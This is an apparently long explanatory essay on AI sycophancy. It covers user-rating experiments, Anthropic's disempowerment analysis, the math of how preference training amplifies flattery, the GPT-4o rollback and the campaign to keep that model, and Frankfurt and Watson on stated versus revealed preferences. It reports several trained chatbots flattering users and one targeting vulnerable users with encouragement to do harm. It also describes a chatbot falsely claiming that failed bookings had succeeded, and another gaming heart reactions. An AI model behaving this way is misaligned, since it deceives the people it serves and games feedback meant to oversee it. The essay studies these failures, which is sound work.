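| Naveed and Fain, objective version | Policy questions | Puts accuracy before agreement | Default | The default |
| Naveed and Fain, sycophantic versions | Policy questions | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Set decisions | Ordinary | Instructed to be more sycophantic | The ordinary one, slightly |

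People's approval seems to rise as a chatbot moves from criticism to the support ordinary assistants give, and to level off or fall beyond that point. Naveed and Fain's experiment is the best evidence for this because it found both halves of the pattern with one model, one set of topics and one set of ratings, so differences between tasks cannot explain it.

The ordinary chatbots in the table differed, though. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include an ordinary assistant among their three, so some of the 54.6% who picked the sycophantic chatbot might have preferred an ordinary one.

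How much support people want may still depend on the task. None of these experiments tested an assistant more sycophantic than an ordinary one on people discussing a painful quarrel. People may soon tire of flattery about a portfolio, but someone who fears they have hurt a friend may want all the reassurance they can get. The founder falls somewhere in between, since her plan is both a financial decision and her own work.

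The task probably matters more for influence. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more when the chatbot supplied more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. A chatbot can explain probabilities to someone estimating a risk, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. This could help explain why AI advice moved people away from their first leanings in the decision tasks, while Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer that they were right. Cheng and colleagues also compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one rather than with no chatbot, which may have contributed to the difference.

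Experience may help people discount a chatbot's bias. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. The researchers suggest that users who expect a model to lean their way can correct for it and still learn from its advice, but don't correct enough when it leans further than they are used to. If so, high ratings for an ordinary assistant may partly reflect useful information that users got from flattering replies.

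### Ratings before and after regret

Experiments last minutes or weeks and concern problems that researchers chose or approved. In the study where they defined situational disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues also analysed 563,612 real interactions that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, classified the conversations in two steps. The first was for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The second was for signs that this had happened. The table compares each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with the overall share of 79.8%.

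| What could be distorted | Example of potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Sign that it had happened | Thumbs-up rate after that sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a doubtful suspicion | Above average | The user adopts the false belief | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user lets Claude decide who is a good person | Above average | The user regrets or disowns the judgement | Well below average |
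| Actions | Claude scripts a message to the user's partner | Above average | The user sends it and regrets it | Well below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of risky conversations, but to disapprove of those that had led them to act against their own judgement. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then told it things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs instead thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and most went on believing what it had confirmed. The founder's later ratings might record the harm if she launched her company, failed and blamed the assistant, but they might not if she went on believing that her customers would stay for two years.

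However, these figures compare different conversations, so they do not show anyone changing their mind. Sharma and colleagues did not collect one rating from a person at the time and another after the consequences. For actions, the regret also came from the same conversation as the rating. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and blamed Claude's influence. As the researchers point out, someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is likely to click thumbs-down.

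The result for false beliefs has a similar weakness. Remarks such as "this makes so much sense" were among the signs that a user had adopted a belief, and satisfied users are more likely to make them. Users who adopted the belief without saying so, or who quietly came to doubt it, would not have been counted. Still, if users had generally given up their false beliefs during the conversation, more of them would presumably have complained.

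It is also unclear how much the above-average ratings for risky conversations reflect approval of the risky behaviour. The pattern held across all topics, so differences between topics, such as programmers with broken code complaining more than people discussing relationships, don't fully explain it. But users rated whole conversations, so they might have liked Claude's patience or its prose, and no user rated a safer answer to the same message for comparison.

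Timing could explain some of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. Because they were concentrated in months when approval was higher, their thumbs-up rate could exceed the overall average by up to about three points even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month.

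Users who give a thumbs up or thumbs down are also self-selected. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that they may not be typical and probably over-report conversations that went very well or very badly.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 110 had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's actions, judging from the rates Anthropic published. Only about 1 in 5,600 contained visible regret over an action, or one for every 50 or so risky conversations. Most of those risky conversations may have been harmless, but some users who later regretted an action would never have returned to say so. Even if every visible regret produced a thumbs-down, a dataset of ratings would mostly contain people's immediate reactions.

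Many of these users got what they asked for, typically by seeking Claude's verdict with questions like "am I wrong?" or telling it to write a message for them. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. The thumbs data is therefore a poor parallel to the case of the founder, who asked for criticism and then rewarded praise.

### What a preference model picks out of 32 answers

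Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favoured disempowering answers, as users seemed to. They used what Anthropic calls a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a conspiracy theory. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers for each, and Opus judged whether each answer supported the distortion.

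The test is called *best-of-N sampling*. The preference model scores N answers to the same prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the scores have no effect on which answer is kept, but their influence grows as N rises towards 32. If the model tended to score disempowering answers higher than others, their share of the kept answers would rise with N, and if it tended to score them lower, their share would fall.

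The share barely changed. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one selector that always picked a disempowering answer when it could and another that always avoided such answers. The preference model resembled neither. It did not reproduce the preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs data seemed to show, but it also did little to discourage them.

An average near zero can hide preferences in both directions. In one example, a tired user with a work deadline had not eaten by early afternoon and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggested eating first, but said the user knew best and asked what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, although Opus had judged that the first supported disempowerment.

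Many people would choose the same answer as the preference model here. The user wanted someone else to make a small decision, and the second answer gave almost the same advice but left the decision to the user. If the test counted many answers like the first as disempowering, a preference model that ignored the label would not always be wrong.

Opus's judging was also inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them. Such random errors make any real preference look smaller, so the test may have missed a slight preference in either direction by the preference model. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result does not show how the preference model would treat ordinary requests.

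### Disapproval and approval in the same people

None of these five studies asked people what they thought of flattery and then recorded whether the same people rewarded it. Cheng and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI in general. Ibrahim and colleagues asked one group what support they wanted and had other groups rate and choose chatbots. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which the value people most often said they wanted from AI was truthfulness, but different people marked down the objective chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded what people liked and chose, but a thumbs-up doesn't show what the user approves of in principle.

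The warning-label experiment came a little closer, because the same people rated a chatbot lower and were still about as sure that they were right. But it did not measure whether they objected to sycophancy itself.

Some users complain about sycophancy without prompting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions of ChatGPT, and about 1.29% of them reported that its sycophancy had damaged the user's trust. One user called the sycophancy "really annoying" and no longer trusted ChatGPT's evaluations. Some lost motivation when they discovered that their confidence rested on flattery. Others welcomed the validation, and a few linked it to principles of psychotherapy or credited it with improving someone's mental health. Nobody matched these comments to the writers' ratings, so the people who complained may also have clicked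 thumbs-down.

A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Confiding in AI* (2026), analysed 36,027 messages from a 21-day trial with 52 users of Replika, a companion chatbot. It found no correlation between how much users liked the chatbot and changes in their well-being, but with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate one. A change in well-being also doesn't show whether users approved of how the chatbot behaved.

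The strongest hint that many people both condemn and reward sycophancy comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which 45.4% of participants did not pick the sycophantic chatbot. If more than 45.4% of participants would have said they did not want an AI to flatter them, some of those people must have picked it. If 80% would have said so, at least 34.6% of participants did both. The researchers did not ask that question, and a person who objects to flattery might not object to a chatbot that supports their views. A study could measure the overlap by asking the question a few weeks before offering the same choice of three chatbots, so that the question does not influence the choice.

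## What training does with a small bias towards flattery

People's preference for agreeable answers is mostly slight, but an assistant trained on their choices can still end up flattering them most of the time. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and even a small lead in score can make the assistant flatter more often than people chose flattery.

### How a small reward gap grows

When developers train an assistant to score highly with a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant's answers become less like those of the model it started from. Without the penalty, the assistant might drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The penalty is a number, β (beta), multiplied by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A small β lets the assistant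 move further from its starting point.

This trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal assistant gives every answer the probability

starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model flatters the founder in 20% of its answers, and flattering answers have the reward lead of 0.25 that came from people picking them 56.2% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2.5), or about 12. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 3 to 1, so the assistant now flatters her in about 75% of its answers. The result depends heavily on β:

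| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 148 | 97% |

If β were 1 and the starting model flattered her half the time, the trained assistant would flatter her 56.2% of the time, as often as people chose flattery. With a smaller β, it would flatter her more often than that.

Real rewards also depend on accuracy, which the example holds equal along with everything else. If flattering answers lost 0.30 for being less accurate, their overall reward would be 0.05 lower than that of other answers, and with β at 0.1 their share would fall from 20% to 13%. The result also depends on the starting rate. If a model flattered in 0.1% of answers, training that multiplied the odds by 12 would raise that to only about 1.2%.

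### The condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes an assistant more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort answers into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. They assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact solution above. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value in their paper means stronger optimization.)

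They prove that training increases agreement with the false belief exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. When optimization is weak, the result depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome.

For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0.3. Among agreeing answers, one in ten is particularly charming and scores 1, and the rest score 0. Correction then has the higher average reward. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% of answers to 18%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%, nearly all of it the charming kind, although a developer who checked only average scores would expect agreement to fall.

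Shapira and colleagues then trace the average rewards back to people's choices. Whether weak optimization increases sycophancy depends on the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can favour correction even when people choose agreement more often. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds slightly favour correction, so weak optimization would reduce sycophancy. The link between rewards and choices is exact only if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one. Otherwise the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

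Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, using factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of N ordinary answers, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest. Anthropic's preference model barely changed the share of disempowering answers in a similar test, and it too may have scored them higher on some prompts but not on others.

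Their proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in the theorem, or zero if the average for answers that correct the belief is already higher. In the founder's case it would be 0.25, which cancels flattery's lead and returns it to 20% of answers. They prove that the resulting assistant is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all assistants that agree no more than the starting model did. The rest of what the assistant learned should therefore change as little as possible.

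The correction does not remove the 20% that was already there. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. The founder's retention figure is unsupported but not known to be false. The researchers warn that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. They did not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

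They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the mistake. If so, the founder is a worse judge of replies to her own plan than a stranger would be. Nobody has tested this by training one assistant on judgements from prompt writers and another on judgements from strangers.

### What happens in actual training

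Training does not always follow the bias in the preference data. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, the preferred answers activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Yet these models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training began. They may have picked up some of it from larger, preference-trained models, which had written many of the example answers used at the earlier stage. The largest increase in agreement with users' opinions after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3, and it came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models with no preference training, and an attempt to repeat it on OpenAI's models that did not.

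A gradual increase is easier to see when researchers change one reward and measure the effect during training, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their AI-judged models. After 10 steps, the models whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and a still modest 3.0 after 1,000, and it had not levelled off.

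Meta published an experiment with real users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. About one in 1,000 messages did. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them.

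| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave. Hardly anyone can have wanted this, and it shows that optimization amplifies whatever happens to accompany approval.

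The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so users may have given the extra hearts in response to harmless warmth. They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to return the following week, so hearts measure attachment as well as approval.

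### Flattering some users or everyone

An assistant that can identify which users reward flattery can score well by flattering only them.

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who rated a chatbot's replies, trained the chatbot on the ratings, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist and some users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and still gave everyone else suitable advice. It identified the users who wanted encouragement from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent, though the researchers report that other cues worked too.

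Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change, since few test questions resemble a message from one of the 2%. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the change, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in another, where the chatbot booked travel for users who could not see when a booking had failed. The chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and with the filter it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

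Williams and colleagues designed the 2% of users to reward harm and picked settings where they expected trouble. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and are recognizable, but it does not estimate how many there are.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when an assistant cannot recognize which users want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted this reassurance. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used for their imagined disputes. Other forum users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

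Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault, and training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault, so it distinguished the two groups as well as before.

Asking for honesty gave almost no protection. When posters at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when they didn't ask. If real users have the same effect, the founder could ask for blunt criticism and still get answers shaped by other people's wish for praise.

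When users stated their goals during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. This fits what Williams and colleagues found. Neither result is reassuring, because an assistant trained without stated goals withholds some correction from everybody, and one trained with them still withholds it from people who want validation.

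Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users and mainly one small model. Commercial assistants probably fall between the two cases, since they have some information about each person from memory and user profiles. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph user profile before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average, without further training.

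### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

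The formula shows how that could happen. In an invented example, the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.1 lower than plain ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.25 higher. With β at 0.1, the primary signal alone would cut flattery from 20% of answers to 8%. If the thumbs signal supplied 40% of the total reward, flattery would rise to 27% instead, even though both signals' scores stayed the same.

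The update did well in most of OpenAI's pre-release checks. Results from the standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. None of the checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

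By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

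OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights on its reward signals, or results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so the episode is consistent with the theory of amplification but does not establish the cause. Meta's experiment is better evidence that the weight on user reactions changes behaviour. In the GPT-4o episode, users' first reactions also misled the people deciding whether to release the model. The testers' unease was closer to a considered judgement, but the company had no procedure for letting it outweigh a favourable metric.

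### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, though most users no longer had the option. Fortune (2026) put that at perhaps 100,000 people. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the trained model so that others could preserve it.

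The campaigners wanted a different version from the April update, which had been gone for more than three months when the protests began. The version they wanted also had a reputation for pleasing people, so their reasons are relevant to whether users would endorse such behaviour after thinking about it.

Much of what they wrote expresses attachment. One user quoted by Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning, and complaints that the new model reasoned badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed a relationship with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the reaction as grief driven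 by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

The largest study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), suggests that this is too simple. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag and used a language model to classify them. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
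|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history of work | 11% |

Many campaigners gave reasons a person could defend calmly. They kept giving them for months after OpenAI publicly admitted that the update was sycophantic, so at least some probably knew about the problem and still wanted the model. Their support is closer to reflective endorsement than a thumbs-up is.

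However, persistence is weak evidence of endorsement, because attachment would also produce it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, distress at parting from an AI grew even as people enjoyed it less. People can also find respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds. Arguing that a company should not remove a model without consent does not imply that the model should flatter anyone. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had chosen to join a campaign, and they leave out people who were glad to see GPT-4o go.

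Users also protest the loss of models that don't flatter them. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans called its replacement inferior. Some of the anger over GPT-4o was probably ordinary annoyance at losing a familiar tool.

The campaign seems to have reflected both attachment and considered approval, with users approving more clearly of warmth, reliability and choice than of flattery. OpenAI likewise said that subscribers had wanted GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and more time to move their creative work, and that this feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some users told the company that the newer models were still not the same. According to Fortune, this was partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship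 these users had formed with GPT-4o.

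## Should a reward model follow stated disapproval?

Training can turn people's slight preference for flattery into an assistant's habit of flattering them, so a developer might put their objections to flattery ahead of their ratings of it. The founder asked for blunt criticism, so the assistant would learn to criticize her plan whichever answer she picked. That would respect what she said she wanted, but people don't always mean quite what they say, and they sometimes condemn an impulse that is better than their principles.

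### From an objection to a training signal

Before training a model on a statement such as "I hate being flattered", a developer has to turn it into judgements about particular answers. If most people in a survey say they do not want unearned praise, the developer could give an AI judge a written principle such as "prefer the answer that gives reasons for its praise", and use the judge's labels instead of users' choices where the two conflict. Developers can also turn complaints into rules, or into tests that block a release, like those OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update.

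A user's instruction can work more narrowly. The developer could label the critical answer as the better reply to the founder, because she asked for criticism, and a warmer answer as the better reply to someone who asked for encouragement. Users already write such instructions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* used a word list to estimate, roughly, that about 8% of the Reddit discussions concerned prompts or settings for reducing sycophancy. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and reported that it now pushed back. Others thought the settings made the model less intelligent. These instructions steer a model after training, whereas labels based on them would train the next model to follow them.

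The developer also has to decide how an objection overrides a rating. Blocking every answer that visibly breaks the rule would only partly work, because training would still favour the violations that the filter missed. In the earlier example, training on ratings raised flattery from 20% of answers to about 75%. With a filter that blocked four out of five flattering answers, flattery would still rise to about 38%. To keep it at 20%, the filter would have to block about 92% of flattering answers.

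Changing the labels in the training data might work better, since the reward model could learn from the flattery the judge caught and give low scores to similar answers the judge missed. But the reward model would also learn the judge's mistakes, such as marking down deserved praise.

### Why an objection might outrank a choice

The best-known philosophical case for following stated disapproval comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It distinguishes *first-order desires*, which are desires to do things, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. People have a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

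Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both give in to every craving. One hates his addiction, struggles against it and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other does not care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*. Someone who recorded only how often each man took the drug could not tell them apart. Yet the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that he took it against his will, because he identifies with his desire to abstain.

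Ratings likewise record which of the founder's desires she acted on when she clicked, but not which one she wanted to act on. Her request for blunt criticism is evidence of the latter, so a developer who ignores it in effect treats her as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires she acts on.

The request can also be a form of self-binding, in which people limit their future choices because they expect to be tempted. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to know what a craving feels like without acting on it, so he may make sure in advance that he can't take the drug. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. If the founder knows that she is easily flattered, her request is like his order to the crew, and training on her click is like untying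 him when he begs.

This argument supports following a person's own instructions much more than following surveys. Odysseus had only himself tied up. If 80% of people condemn flattery and a developer bans it for everyone, the ban also applies to the other 20%, who did not agree to it.

Even a person's own instruction can outlast her reasons for it. If the founder writes a month later that she has had an awful week and would like some encouragement, she may be giving in to temptation or may have changed her mind. A developer could let her change the setting whenever she likes but delay the change until the next day, which would protect her from a passing impulse and leave her in charge.

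### Does a higher-order desire have more authority?

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a desire does not gain authority by being about another desire. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person could be a wanton about second-order volitions too, not caring which of them prevails.

For example, the founder might enjoy praise, want not to be moved by it, and wish she were less suspicious of kindness. The last desire is about the second, which is about the first. Being the highest of the three doesn't show that the last desire represents her better than the others do, so it doesn't automatically have more authority.

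Frankfurt anticipated part of this problem. He argues in the original essay that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with one desire, after which no question about higher levels remains. Watson replies that this is arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go further.

Peeters (2016) traces two later answers from Frankfurt in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. One compares the decision to checking a sum. A person can always redo the calculation, but stopping is not arbitrary when there is no reason to expect a different result. The other answer relies on satisfaction, which means having no inclination to change how things stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives.

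A developer could look for satisfaction in this sense by checking whether someone leaves an instruction in place for months or keeps changing it. But people can stop resisting something because they are used to it or have given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* also notes that theories of this type do not require the endorsing attitude to be rational or well informed. If Frankfurt is right, the founder's objection to flattery is truly her own, but she could still be wrong to object.

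Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking this would be good in any way. For Watson, the source of a motive matters, rather than its level in a hierarchy of desires. A person's values are the aims and principles that, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", they would describe as part of a good life.

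This fits the founder better than Frankfurt's theory does. She may have no opinion about her own desires and object to flattery simply because she thinks an accurate picture of her business is worth having. Watson argues that people's wishes about their own desires usually follow from such judgements about what is worth doing.

However, Watson warns that people can express something as a value without valuing it. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may say so, and feel guilty about leaving, while seeing no good reason to stay married. Someone taught that praise spoils people might condemn encouragement in the same way. The opposite error is possible too, because a desire can affect a person's judgement while it lasts. While the founder is enjoying the flattering answer, she might sincerely say that an assistant ought to be this supportive, and regret it the next morning.

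Watson and Frankfurt both later weakened the link between what people endorse and what they think is best. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that people can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun, even if they do not think it is best. Frankfurt came to accept that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone may therefore disapprove of a chatbot's compliments, leave them switched on and feel no inner conflict.

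### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

The strongest counterexample to following stated disapproval comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in the American South before the Civil War, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him. His conscience torments him and he decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance, he lies to protect Jim. He then blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

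In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett used Huck's story to show that sympathy can be better than a person's moral principles. An assistant trained to follow Huck's considered disapproval of his own sympathy would have helped him hand Jim over. Following Huck's second-order volitions would have led to the same result, because he wishes that his sympathy did not move him.

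Watson could reply that Huck only absorbed his belief in slavery from his society, but Huck also reasons from it, feels ashamed when he acts against it and cannot see what is wrong with it. A developer who asked him in a calm moment would probably find that he still endorsed it.

Bennett advises people to check their principles against their sympathies, while remembering that sympathies can also mislead. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may want to hold the child close, but she should let the doctor examine it.

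In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly explains why Huck deserves credit for his impulse and is not just lucky that it led him to do right. During their journey, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never states this as a principle. His reluctance to betray Jim is a response to Jim's personhood, which is what makes betrayal wrong.

On that account, the founder's attraction to flattery is unlike Huck's sympathy if she would have enjoyed the praise just as much for a worse plan. A researcher could test this by offering people the same praise for their strong work and their weak work. If they chose it equally often, their attraction to it would not depend on the quality of the work. If they chose it mainly for the strong work, or when they were close to giving up on something worthwhile, their choices might reflect good judgement that their stated objection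 to flattery leaves out.

### Who decides which side is the real person?

Most readers readily say that the better part of Huck protected Jim, but they already think slavery is evil. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, tested how much people's own values affect these judgments. Participants read about people whose behaviour had changed and were asked whether the change reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when the change was for the better, such as a neglectful father becoming a caring one.

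When the changes were politically contested, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in the changes their own side approves of. In a third experiment, a person's feelings and beliefs conflicted. Participants' judgments about which reflected the true self again depended on which they thought was morally good, and did not consistently favour either feelings or beliefs.

A developer who says that the founder "really" wants criticism may therefore just value honesty. A colleague who cares more about kindness might say that the founder wants reassurance deep down and that her request for bluntness is bravado. The experiments show that a strong feeling about which side is the real person is poor evidence that the feeling is right, though they do not show that the developer and the colleague are both wrong, or that there is nothing to be right about. It would be more candid for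 the developer to say that the assistant should be accurate about business plans, and to defend that as a value, than to claim to have discovered the founder's true self.

### Ranking social media by what people say they want

Social media researchers have tried putting statements ahead of behaviour. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm picked tweets it predicted the user would engage with, for instance by replying. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

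The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

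In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues rebuilt each timeline from the ten tweets that the user had most wanted to see. The new timelines were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

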